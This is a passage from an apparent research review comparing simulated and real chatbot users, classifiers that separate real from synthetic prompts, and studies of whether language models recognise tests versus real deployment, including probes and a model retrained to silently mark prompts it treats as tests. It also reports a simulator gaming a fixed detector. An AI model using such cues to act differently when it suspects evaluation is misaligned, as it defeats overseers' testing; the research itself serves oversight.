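The prompted simulators in realsim praised the chatbot much more often than people did. A model labelled the feedback in each user message, for example as praise, criticism, a request to try again or no feedback. Liu and colleagues calculated the total variation distance, which is the share of labels that would have to change for the simulator's mix to match people's. The distance was 45% for GPT-4o-mini and 28% for GPT-5.2 with the generic persona, and 7% for UserLM.

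These distances limit how much the feedback in one message can reveal about whether the user is a model or a person. If both were equally likely, a chatbot using only the feedback label could tell GPT-4o-mini from a person at most 73% of the time. The limit is 64% for GPT-5.2 and 53% for UserLM, which is little better than guessing. Repeated praise would add some evidence.

Simulated users also expressed more emotion, often joy. GPT-5.2 was again closer to people than GPT-4o-mini, with a distance of 5% compared with 19% for the generic persona. People's emotions depended more on the task. For example, people expressed sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names, but UserLM did not reproduce this difference.

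Simulated users also revealed more about themselves, including invented relationships, past activities and plans. Tailored personas increased the mismatch with real users for all three prompted models. This is probably because models tend to repeat the personal details they are given, whereas a real person with diabetes may ask for a recipe without ever mentioning the diagnosis.

Real users give personal details when a task needs them. In conversations about job applications, they mentioned past clients and colleagues, but UserLM did not. Another person gave a patient's blood pressure, temperature and five-day history of coughing, and asked for a diagnosis. UserLM, instructed only to get a diagnosis, made up a 13-year-old boy having a panic attack. The detail in a real request often comes from the user's own situation, and a 20-word summary of the request leaves it out.

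Real users mostly wanted facts or a finished text, whereas simulated users more often asked for analysis or advice on how to do something. In the job conversations, for example, real users asked the chatbot to write a CV, while GPT-4o-mini asked how to improve one.

### What the two studies treat as real

UserLM had an advantage in realsim because it was trained on WildChat, the source of many of the test conversations. But Liu and colleagues also followed the advice of UserLM's developers to reject messages of fewer than 3 or more than 25 words. Its 90 words per conversation partly reflect this rule, so they don't show that UserLM is naturally briefer than people.

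The real conversations were also unusual, because Liu and colleagues kept only those in which the user spent at least four turns on one task, whereas most WildChat conversations end after one exchange. The user writes an average of 150 words in total across a selected conversation, fewer than the roughly 220 words in an average single WildChat message, so these conversations must contain few long pasted documents. A 131-word message from GPT-5.2 is therefore long for this kind of conversation but would not be unusual in WildChat as a whole.

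Both studies also rely on public logs to define realistic behaviour. UserLM was trained on conversations from a free website in 2023 and 2024, and realsim's conversations come from similar sites. People on these sites may have been terser or less patient than people who pay for a chatbot or use one at work.

### Tests on other tasks and newer models

Later studies agree most clearly that simulated users are more polite than real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared the two in tests of AI agents and found words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of simulated users' messages and 19.9% of people's. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) found a larger gap, with a politeness rate of 0.50 for a basic simulator and 0.15 for people.

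The evidence on message length is mixed. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, the basic simulator wrote 54.6 words per message and people wrote 9.2, but *Lost in Simulation* found that simulators and people wrote messages of similar length. Both used customer-service tests from the same family, so differences in models and prompts probably explain much of the disagreement. Wordiness seems to be common in simulators but avoidable.

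Findings on emotion also differ. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that real users were more direct and more emotional than simulated ones, especially about poor service and delivery problems. In realsim, simulated users were more emotional. Both findings could be true if simulated users express more pleasure and real customers express more anger.

Other work suggests that spelling and sentence structure can change separately. *TRACER* (2026) examined why simulated users failed to pass as human. A lack of typos, fillers and unfinished sentences counted against 94% to 99% of samples from Gemini and Doubao models, but against only 3% of those from TRACER-7B, a simulator trained to behave more like real users. Overly neat sentences still counted against 17% of TRACER-7B's samples.

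*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of simulated users with people. It uses τ-bench, a test in which a model works as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop. Another model normally plays the customer, but in this study 451 people acted out the same 165 tasks as 31 simulators. The simulators gave complete information up front and, when the agent made a mistake, tended to try another approach without complaint. This made the test easier, and the agent succeeded more often with the simulators than with people.

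Zhou and colleagues scored how closely simulated users match people from 0 to 100, combining behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The gap was widest for writing style, where people scored 87.4 and GPT-5.1 scored 47.3. A threefold difference in how often people and a simulator do something scores 50. But the participants were playing a part too, and someone with a real refund at stake might have been angrier.

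UserLM scored 62.0 overall, below GPT-5.1's 73.5. It was trained with short summaries of what WildChat users wanted, but a customer has to give exact order numbers and dates. Training on real messages seems to have made UserLM resemble the users of one log without preparing it for a different task.

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, tried to fix this weakness. They trained a simulator, UserLM-2.0, with rewards for conveying the whole task and for fooling a detector of simulated users. They had to keep retraining the detector because, against a fixed one, the simulator soon learned to score high by writing much longer messages in shorter conversations.

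In their final, fairly lenient test, a conversation passed as natural if at least one of three detectors rated it as likely to be human. UserLM-2.0 passed 71.8% of the time, while GPT-5.6-Sol, a recent model and the best of the prompted assistants, passed 10.2%. This isn't a fully independent confirmation of the original result, because two of the researchers had also worked on UserLM.

Suh and colleagues, a separate group, trained two assistants through reinforcement learning, one with a UserLM-style simulator they had trained on WildChat and the other with an ordinary model playing the user. They then had 283 people work on a piece of writing and choose between two assistants' replies at each turn. The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the starting model. The one trained with the ordinary model won 50.6%, which is no better than chance.

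Suh and colleagues also tried larger simulators and graded the resulting assistants on WildBench. Larger simulators produced significantly better assistants only when they were trained on real messages. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently but not more like a typical person. WildBench comes from WildChat, so it may favour simulators trained on that log, but the study with participants doesn't have this problem.

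### Simulated users who argue

Some newer simulators produce users who are harder to please than the idealized user. *Real or Robotic?* (2024) cut WildChat conversations off after the chatbot's first reply, had a model write the user's next message, and compared it with what the user really wrote. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, applied a similar method to 1,777 conversations in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Another model then judged whether the next message pushed back, meaning that the user doubted or rejected the reply or insisted on their own view.

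| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Four of the five simulators pushed back more than people did, although the Claude figures come from only about 200 conversations. Luna was both more argumentative and more appreciative than people. It acknowledged the chatbot's reply in 26.0% of messages after an endorsement, compared with 5.5% for people, who more often just continued with what they were doing.

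Luna's objections depended on whether the chatbot's position was correct. After the chatbot endorsed a position, Luna pushed back 16% of the time when the judging model considered the position correct and 58% when it considered the position incorrect. Real users pushed back 7% and 12% of the time. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the chatbot agreed that an outside observer never sees an object cross the edge. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained what was wrong with it.

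A person who holds a mistaken belief rarely corrects it as soon as someone agrees with them. Pushback after an endorsement is therefore 3.3 times as likely to come from Luna as from a person, compared with 1.3 times for pushback after a challenge. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because the main judge came from the same model family as Luna, and Huang found almost no difference in how people and Luna reacted to being challenged when using one of two other judges.

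Huang also gave Luna examples of how real users reacted to similar replies. Luna's overall rate of pushback fell to about 24%, closer to that of real users, but the rate was still the same whether a reply agreed or disagreed.

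## How well classifiers separate real prompts from curated and synthetic ones

A prompt's length, subject or spelling alone seldom shows where it came from, but a classifier can weigh hundreds of features at once, so its accuracy indicates how much they reveal together. Researchers can also compare how well language models predict the prompts, compare embeddings, or ask people or models to judge their source. None of the studies below trained a classifier to tell WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M from Alpaca, Dolly or Open Assistant, so the evidence comes from related comparisons.

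### Training a classifier on source labels

To measure separability, researchers take equal numbers of prompts from each source, label each prompt with its source, and hold some back, often a fifth. They train a classifier on the rest and test it on the held-back prompts, because a flexible classifier can memorise its training examples. A common choice is logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of a prompt's features into the probability that it came from a given source.

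The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the chance that the classifier gives a random real prompt a higher score than a random curated one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether the classifier's cut-off between "real" and "curated" is in the right place.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, catalogued 129 public datasets and trained classifiers on a few of them. They measured 63 grammatical features of each prompt: the shares of 18 parts of speech, such as nouns, and of 45 grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Classifiers using only these features separated prompts from blog posts, Reddit comments and Wikipedia passages with an F1 score of 0.82. Classifiers using sentence embeddings reached 0.90.

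A second classifier sorted prompts into business, medicine, coding, finance and creative writing. Its average F1 score was 0.90 with the grammatical features and 0.97 with embeddings. Each subject came from a single dataset, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the datasets rather than the subjects. The scores also don't measure how well real prompts can be told from curated ones.

Zhang and colleagues added a second dataset for each subject. The table compares the classifier's average F1 scores when it trained on both datasets with its scores when it trained on one and classified the other. Guessing would score 0.20.

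| Features | Trained on both datasets | Trained on one, tested on the other |
|---|---|---|
| 8 formatting features | 0.677 | 0.329 |
| 55 grammatical and formatting features | 0.913 | 0.525 |
| The same without the 8 formatting features | 0.893 | 0.605 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.964 | 0.740 |

Dropping the formatting features made the classifier slightly worse on familiar datasets and better on new ones, because it had been relying partly on quirks of particular datasets. A classifier trained on WildChat and Dolly could easily have the same problem. It might score very well on held-out prompts from those two sources and much worse on a company's live traffic.

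Curated datasets acquire quirks from contributors copying the examples they are given and from the datasets' own formats. *LINGO* (2023) reports that 70% of the sample questions in the instructions for DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, began with "How many" and a word such as "yards" or "points", as did about 62% of the questions that contributors then wrote. In Self-Instruct, a model-written dataset whose method Alpaca adapted, Zhang and colleagues found that the most distinctive word was "output", which reflects the dataset's layout.

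Their grammatical counts also suggest differences that may be less accidental. The main verb or predicate makes up 4.4% of the words and punctuation marks in ShareGPT, 6.0% in Open Assistant, 7.7% in Dolly and 7.9% in Self-Instruct. Each sentence has one, so sentences average about 23 words and marks in ShareGPT, 17 in Open Assistant and 13 in the other two. ShareGPT's users may write longer sentences, but they may also leave out full stops or paste in code that the software counts as one long sentence.

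### Classifiers for human and model-written text

More is known about separating human-written from model-written text in general. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) collected conversations, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, stories and BBC news reports, all from before ChatGPT's release. Seven open models wrote counterparts from the same titles, summaries or descriptions, which kept the subjects similar. The researchers cut every text to about 400 tokens to keep the lengths similar too.

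Logistic regression classifiers trained on 67 grammatical and vocabulary features, such as the past tense and nouns formed from verbs, had AUROCs ranging from 0.970 for stories to 0.999 for conversations. A single classifier for all five kinds of text scored lower, at 0.949, probably because the features that distinguish model-written text in news reports differ from those in conversations.

None of these texts are prompts, which should be harder to classify because they are shorter. Nieth and colleagues chose 400 tokens because feature counts stabilize at about that length. A rate measured over 20 tokens varies about 4.5 times as much as one measured over 400. If all the variation came from text length and the scores followed bell curves, an AUROC of 0.949 would fall to about 0.64. The real drop would be smaller because some of the variation comes from differences between writers rather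 than text length.

Classifiers of this kind also do worse on unfamiliar material. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez et al., 2026) covers 284 features and text from 30 models. AUROC was 0.969 when the training data included the same models and kinds of text as the test data, and 0.883 when both were new. Measures of vocabulary variety remained useful throughout, but the usefulness of most other features depended on the model or the kind of text.

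Another of their tests shows why AUROC alone can mislead. El Attar and colleagues repeatedly trained the classifier without one kind of text and one model family, then tested it on that combination. The average AUROC was still 0.951, but the average F1 was only 0.602. The classifier mostly ranked texts in the right order, but its scores shifted on unfamiliar material, so the old cut-off no longer worked well. A chatbot that had learned to tell real users' prompts apart from those in its training data could have the same trouble with users unlike any it had seen.

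The texts in both studies came from models doing ordinary writing tasks, not imitating users. Training on real users' messages can make a model's text much harder to recognise, as the detector scores for UserLM showed.

### Measuring a model's surprise

Researchers can also separate sources without training a classifier. They fine-tune one copy of a language model on dataset A and another on dataset B, then use each copy to compute the average negative log probability of the tokens in a new prompt. Perplexity is the exponential of this average. If the average is lower under copy A than under copy B, the prompt is more likely to have come from dataset A.

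Small differences in how well two models predict each token compound quickly over a text. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained models on seven large collections of web pages. On pages from one collection, C4, the model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 30.5, while the model trained on FineWeb, a similarly filtered collection, had a perplexity of 34.2. The C4 model therefore gave each token about 1.12 times as much probability, on average. Over 20 tokens, that ratio compounds to about 10 to 1.

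The WildChat paper's cross-dataset test, described earlier, used the same kind of measurement for a different purpose. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama 2 on 70% of each dataset's opening prompts and used the other 30% for testing. The copy trained on WildChat did well, so they concluded that WildChat contains requests like those in the other datasets.

Mansour and Heckel also trained a model on an equal mixture of their seven collections. On each collection, it came second only to the model trained on that collection alone. A classifier could still tell C4 from FineWeb 88% of the time, so one model can cover two sources well even when a classifier can separate them.

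Coverage is also asymmetric. If WildChat contains many Alpaca-like requests, an Alpaca prompt won't look out of place in it. But a language model trained only on Alpaca would probably assign a very low probability to a pasted essay or a copied jailbreak.

The WildChat copy was trained on prompts from April to September 2023, so the result doesn't describe the later log, which has bursts of template traffic. If Zhao and colleagues split the prompts at random, prompts from the same template could also have landed in both the training and test portions. The WildChat copy would then predict the test prompts better than it would predict prompts from new users.

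### Why overlapping plots can mislead

Zhao and colleagues also embedded 10,000 opening prompts from each dataset with an OpenAI model. They plotted WildChat against each of the other datasets using t-SNE, which reduces embeddings to two dimensions while keeping close neighbours together where possible. WildChat's points overlapped almost perfectly with those of the other datasets and covered extra areas. This supports their claim that WildChat is more diverse, but it doesn't show that the sources can't be separated.

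Each of these embeddings contains 1,536 numbers, but a plot can show only two, so groups that overlap in the plot may still be separable in the full embeddings. In the same way, two sheets of paper held one centimetre apart, one above the other, overlap completely when seen from above, although their heights separate them. If prompts differ mainly in subject, t-SNE will arrange them mainly by subject, and the plot may not show a small but consistent difference in wording. Embeddings also mainly capture meaning, so they may already have lost some of the difference in wording.

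Density is also hard to read from such plots, because two sources can cover the same area even if one has ten times as many prompts in part of it.

Zhang and colleagues plotted seven datasets with a different method and found that Dolly, Open Assistant and ShareGPT overlapped. They then used k-means to sort the full 384-number embeddings into seven groups, without using the source labels. If every prompt is assigned to the most common dataset in its group, 56% are assigned correctly, compared with a little over 14% for a random grouping of seven equally large datasets. The overlap is therefore far from complete, although two of the seven datasets cover only medicine or business and are easy to pick out by subject.

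A distance between whole collections is more informative than a plot. Nieth and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is the average similarity between pairs of texts within collection A, plus the average within collection B, minus twice the average between them. To see how large a distance could arise by chance, they calculated it for random, non-overlapping samples of human text. Texts from each of the seven models were further from the human texts than these samples were from each other. Because the distance describes whole collections, it can be well beyond chance even when single texts are hard to classify.

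### Where people fail and classifiers succeed

*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) tested whether people can tell real political prompts from templated and synthetic ones. It used 120 sets of three prompts on subjects such as immigration and climate change. In each set, one prompt came from public chat logs, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote another after seeing 20 real examples, and the third was a template with the topic filled in. Three people ranked the prompts in each set by how likely a real person would be to type them.

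| Source of the prompt | Average rank, all prompts | Requests for writing help | Requests for information | Requests for opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 1.25 | 1.27 | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.26 | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.39 |
| Templates | 1.53 | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.56 |

A lower rank means the prompt seemed more realistic. Raters could give ties and must have done so often, because the three overall averages add up to only 4.04, and without ties they would add up to 6. Even the templated prompts, with an average rank of 1.53, came first or joint first at least 47% of the time. The three raters agreed only weakly on the order, with a score of 0.21, where 1 is full agreement.

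On average, people found Claude's prompts as realistic as real ones. They rated its requests for opinions as less realistic than real ones and its requests for writing help as more realistic, and these differences nearly cancel out in the average. A classifier could use both differences to separate Claude's prompts from real ones. Chalkidis didn't train a classifier on these prompts, so how well one would do is unknown. The result also depends on a recent model having real prompts to imitate, which wasn't the case for the older instruction datasets.

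Mansour and Heckel compared people with a classifier on the same task. Two machine-learning researchers looked at sample texts from C4 and FineWeb, then sorted 50 new texts from each. They were right 63% of the time, while a classifier with 160 million parameters, which is small by current standards, was right 88% of the time.

The classifier does better than people partly because it trained on 160 million tokens from each collection, many times more than a person could read. But more examples may not be enough to help people. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), people could browse as many labelled images as they liked before deciding which of three datasets an image came from. They were generally right 40% to 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

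Classifiers also use details that people overlook because they don't affect meaning. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and other formatting from web text, a newly trained classifier's accuracy fell from 87% to 72%. It must have reached 72% using vocabulary, subject matter and similar features. They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the texts using three different prompts. Accuracy was 83% with a prompt that preserved the original structure and 66% with one that discouraged paragraphs and lists. If the same is true of instruction-tuning prompts, rewriting a dataset with a model would hide some signs of its origin but not all.

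Expectations can also mislead people. The guidelines in Chalkidis's study listed typos and casual language as signs of a real user, with a warning that these signs could be misleading. A model that imitates them may convince a human judge but still overuse certain sentence patterns. A classifier learns whatever separates its training examples, without prior assumptions about how a real user should sound.

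Researchers sometimes use language models as judges instead. *Fence* (2026), a paper on small guardrail models, gives the judge one real and one synthetic sample and asks which is real. It tells the judge to consider only features such as fluency and language patterns, not whether the facts fit the context. If a judge scores each sample separately and picks the one with the higher score, its accuracy on random pairs equals its AUROC and can be compared directly with a classifier's AUROC.

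### From one feature to several

A useful cue can still make a poor classifier when real prompts are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of real prompts and 2% of curated ones begin without a capital letter. A missing capital then has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of the prompt being real. If real and curated prompts are equally common, a prompt without the capital has a 95% probability of being real, but if there is only one real prompt for every 100 curated ones, the probability is 17%.

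A classifier that used only this feature would have an AUROC of 0.69. In a random pair of one real and one curated prompt, only the real prompt lacks the capital 39.2% of the time, and only the curated prompt lacks it 1.2% of the time. The other 59.6% of pairs are tied, and on those the classifier can do no better than chance. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is when the feature appears, while the AUROC also depends on how often it appears.

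If a classifier correctly labels 88% of real prompts and 88% of curated or synthetic ones, a verdict of "real" has a likelihood ratio of 88 to 12, or about 7. When the prior odds that a prompt is real are 1 to 100, that verdict raises the probability to only about 7%. High accuracy on a balanced test can therefore leave a prompt's source quite uncertain when one of the sources is rare.

Suppose that leaving out the final full stop also occurs in 40% of real prompts and 2% of curated ones. If the two habits were independent within each source, a prompt with both would have a likelihood ratio of 20 × 20, or 400. That would raise the odds that the prompt is real from 1:100 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. But people who skip capitals often skip full stops too. If both habits occur together in 30% of real prompts and 1% of curated ones, the true ratio is 30, and the probability is only 23%.

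Logistic regression reduces this double counting by fitting all the weights together. If two features usually occur together, it sets their weights so that their combined effect best fits the training data.

### Matching length, language, topic and duplicates

A classifier can be accurate because the two datasets contain different mixes of requests, even if each kind of request is written the same way in both. Suppose casual wording appears in 30% of homework questions and 10% of business requests, in a log and a curated dataset alike. If homework makes up 80% of the log and 20% of the curated set, and the rest is business, casual wording is nearly twice as common in the log (26% of prompts) as in the curated set (14%).

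A classifier trained to separate WildChat prompts from Alpaca prompts could do well using length, language and repetition alone, by learning that very long, Chinese or templated prompts come from WildChat. To measure how much style contributes, a researcher would first keep one copy of each template and put all of a user's prompts on the same side of the split between training and test data. The researcher would then remove redaction marks and leftover labels, and compare prompts in the same language, of similar length and on similar subjects.

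Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, matches prompts for length and shows why that isn't enough. The study compares benchmark questions with the opening prompts of ShareGPT conversations, so it concerns tests and deployment rather than training data. The median length was 248 characters for the benchmark questions and 113 for the ShareGPT prompts. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew an equal number of ShareGPT prompts from each band, which left 1,076 of each.

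The classifier was a linear probe, a logistic regression applied to the internal activity of a small Llama 3 model. After length matching, it labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests and none of the ShareGPT prompts. But the probe had learned to recognise layout. When another model rewrote ShareGPT prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in an academic tone without changing the layout had almost no effect.

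Devbunova then trained a probe on benchmark questions, casual test questions, ordinary ShareGPT prompts and rewritten ones, so that layout no longer indicated whether a prompt was a test. The share of rewritten prompts misclassified as tests fell to 7.2%. Devbunova interprets this as the probe learning to distinguish testing from deployment. The probe may instead have learned to recognise the particular sources, since all the casual test questions came from a single dialogue dataset.

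A stricter method is to write matched prompts from scratch. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair have the same task, style and length, and differ only in wording that suggests a test or a real user. This removes most accidental differences, but invented pairs can't show how often real users write in a particular way.

Matching also removes information that a deployed model could use. If WildChat's prompts are longer than those in the training data, a model could use length to tell them apart, even if length doesn't count as style. Without matching, a classifier's AUROC reflects all the differences between the datasets, including accidents of how researchers collected the data. After matching, it estimates how well the classifier separates prompts that make similar requests at similar length. If AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.70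 after matching, for example, most of the separation would have come from the mix of requests rather than their phrasing.

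## How well language models recognise real conversations

A chat model can recognise a real conversation using only what it learned in ordinary training, without the labelled examples of tests and real conversations that a classifier is trained on. Researchers look for this ability by asking the model whether a conversation is a test, searching its internal activity for the distinction, or counting how often it mentions testing unprompted.

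How often a model identifies tests when asked and how often it mentions them unprompted can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Anyone who counted only those mentions would have concluded that the newer model was worse at recognising tests.

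### Asking the model

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each transcript came from a test or from deployment. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic transcripts, in which a model works through a task with tools. Devbunova reports that people scored about 0.92, above the models' best overall score.

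Agentic transcripts can contain signs, other than anything a user wrote, that the model is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) mentions one that Needham and colleagues identified, a tool for submitting the answer. In ordinary chat, a model has little evidence besides the words of the conversation.

Li and colleagues updated the benchmark with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from deployment. The model reads a whole transcript and answers up to five questions, such as whether the exchange was meant to accomplish a practical task or to measure the model's performance. Its score for the transcript is the share of its answers that indicate a test.

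Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and asked every model those five. Li and colleagues drew up a list of 20 questions and picked the best set for each model. They tried all 20 on a fifth of the transcripts and compared all 21,699 combinations of up to five. With so many combinations and only about 130 transcripts, some sets will do well by luck, so they checked the method on held-out transcripts for four models. Across the six models they studied most closely, the gain over the older questions ranged from nothing to 0.08, and no question was in the best set for all six.

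| Developer | Models, oldest first | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four developers of open models | DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5, GLM-5.1 | 0.78 to 0.81 |

For each of the three large developers, the newest model scored higher than the developer's other models. But all twelve models date from March 2026 or earlier, so the results don't cover the stronger models released since.

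A model with a high AUROC can still label many real conversations as tests. In a separate experiment with real coding sessions, six models chose "evaluation" about half the time. If tests and real sessions were equally common, then even if the models labelled every test correctly, a session they labelled "evaluation" would have odds of only about 2 to 1 of being a test.

A model's verdict also depends on which question it is asked. For transcripts from SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, GPT-5.4 almost never said that the aim was to measure performance, but it usually said that the exchange came from a benchmark. Both answers are defensible, because fixing a bug is a practical task even when it is used as a test. Models weigh the same evidence differently, too. In one transcript, the user asked for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and warned that the final message would be graded. Claude Opus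 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the warning as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 argued that real workflows also include reviews.

Asking a model whether a conversation is real may also lead it to consider a possibility it would otherwise have ignored, and the model may not answer honestly. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice unasked, but this holds only if the answers are honest.

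### What counts as deployment

The deployment half of the benchmark comes from many places:

| Source | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| DataClaw, mostly coding sessions that users published | 115 |
| Public chats scraped from the web | 56 |
| WildBench, prompts from WildChat users | 30 |
| Anthropic's red-team prompts | 20 |
| Two collections of toxic prompts | 20 |
| ChatGPT and Gemini share links | 18 |
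| CodeChat, conversations between developers and chatbots | 18 |
| CDial-Bias, dialogues for studying social bias | 15 |
| Sessions in which an agent misbehaved | 13 |
| Three other collections of agent sessions | 28 |

Some of this isn't ordinary use. People wrote the red-team prompts to attack a model, and WildBench is a benchmark. One of the toxic collections, RealToxicityPrompts, also supplies ten of the test transcripts, so prompts from the same source have opposite labels.

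The 55 red-team, toxic and bias transcripts, which make up 17% of the deployment half, probably lower the scores. If a model couldn't tell them from tests, it would rank them correctly only half the time, and an overall AUROC of 0.89 would then mean 0.97 on the other deployment transcripts.

The mix of tasks has the opposite effect. About 44% of the deployment transcripts are agentic, compared with 24% of the tests. Labelling every agentic transcript as deployment and every chat as a test would give an AUROC of 0.60 without considering what the user wrote.

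### How much the user's words contribute

The transcripts include the chatbot's replies, which considerably affect the judging model's verdict. In the coding experiment, six models each judged about 50 real sessions from every model in the group, including themselves. All six rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like deployment. Differences between the models that wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in scores.

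Users of different models might ask for different things. To check whether this affected the scores, Li and colleagues cut each conversation down to the user's first message and one reply. With the original reply, requests from GPT-5.4 sessions averaged 0.72. With the judging model's own reply instead, the same requests averaged 0.41. For Opus 4.5 sessions, the averages were 0.57 and 0.49. The user's words were identical in both conditions, so the replies caused the difference.

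When a live user's first message arrives, the model has no reply to read, so its score on whole transcripts is a poor guide to what it could infer from that message. The effect also persisted when the judging model rewrote up to nine messages at the end of a conversation, which is a problem for tests that replay logged conversations.

To reduce the effect, the researchers grouped the deployment transcripts by the family of the model that wrote the replies, then shifted each group's scores slightly towards the pattern for the judging model's own family. This raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07, close to the result from own-family transcripts alone. Some of the gain may be artificial. Each score is based on at most five questions, so it has at most six possible values, and many test and deployment transcripts tie. Changing only the deployment scores breaks those ties and can raise AUROC even if the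 model is no better at telling the two kinds of transcript apart. The AUROC figures in the table of models don't include this correction.

### Signals inside the model

Instead of asking a model, researchers can examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Nguyen and colleagues did this with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it questions about whether it knew it was being evaluated, each once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no". They subtracted the average activations for "no" from those for "yes" to get a direction. They then scored each new prompt by how strongly its activations point in that direction, averaged over its tokens.

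On a standard set of short test and deployment prompts, this probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. Another probe, built from the standard set itself, reached 0.829. Both probes' figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried all 80 layers of the model and kept the layer that scored best on that set.

They then applied the first probe to four sets of deception tests. It classed 37% of the prompts in one set as tests, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. The set with the lowest percentage contains short descriptions of situations that could plausibly be real.

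*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* extends the method to six open models, with probes built from its 16 matched pairs. The main comparison used WildChat prompts and questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. Every model had at least one layer with an AUROC above 0.7. At several other layers the AUROC was below 0.5, so the probe ranked the prompts the wrong way round more often than not. In the Olmo 3 models, the distinction was present before instruction tuning and became clearer after it. Some of what models learn about how people write to chatbots therefore seems to come from pretraining.

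The measured signal also depends on the chat template, which marks where each message starts and ends. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) tested three templates on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The default template gave much higher AUROC peaks than the other two.

A probe that separates two datasets may not show how the model interpreted a particular prompt. To test this, Donnelly and colleagues retrained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it treated a prompt as a test, without discussing whether it was one. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations, using ten probes and two other methods built on the original model. None predicted it reliably. The retrained model may not represent tests exactly as an ordinary one does, but the result is a reason not to equate a high probe score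 with recognition.

### What models mention unprompted

Models seldom mention testing, even when the prompts give them a reason to. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, each model wrote three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. GPT-5.4 found no sign of evaluation awareness in 93.9% to 99.8% of the answers, depending on the model. The probe scores barely predicted which prompts would lead to a mention, with a correlation below 0.19 for every model. But pushing a model's activations towards the test side made mentions more frequent, so the probe direction has some connection with the topic.

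When models mention testing, they are often talking to real users. Donnelly and colleagues counted two kinds of remark in the original Qwen model's reasoning, those inferring that someone was evaluating it and those merely noting that the prompt looked like a test question. The last column shows how often the retrained version added its sign.

| Source of the prompts | Infers an evaluation | Notes a test question | Retrained model adds the sign |
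|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions | 0.0% | 34.5% | 90.8% |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common errors | 2.5% | 43.0% | 89.4% |
| IFEval, instructions with checkable rules | 8.5% | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 14.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| SG-Bench, jailbreak version | 29.5% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| WildChat | 9.5% | 7.5% | 7.7% |

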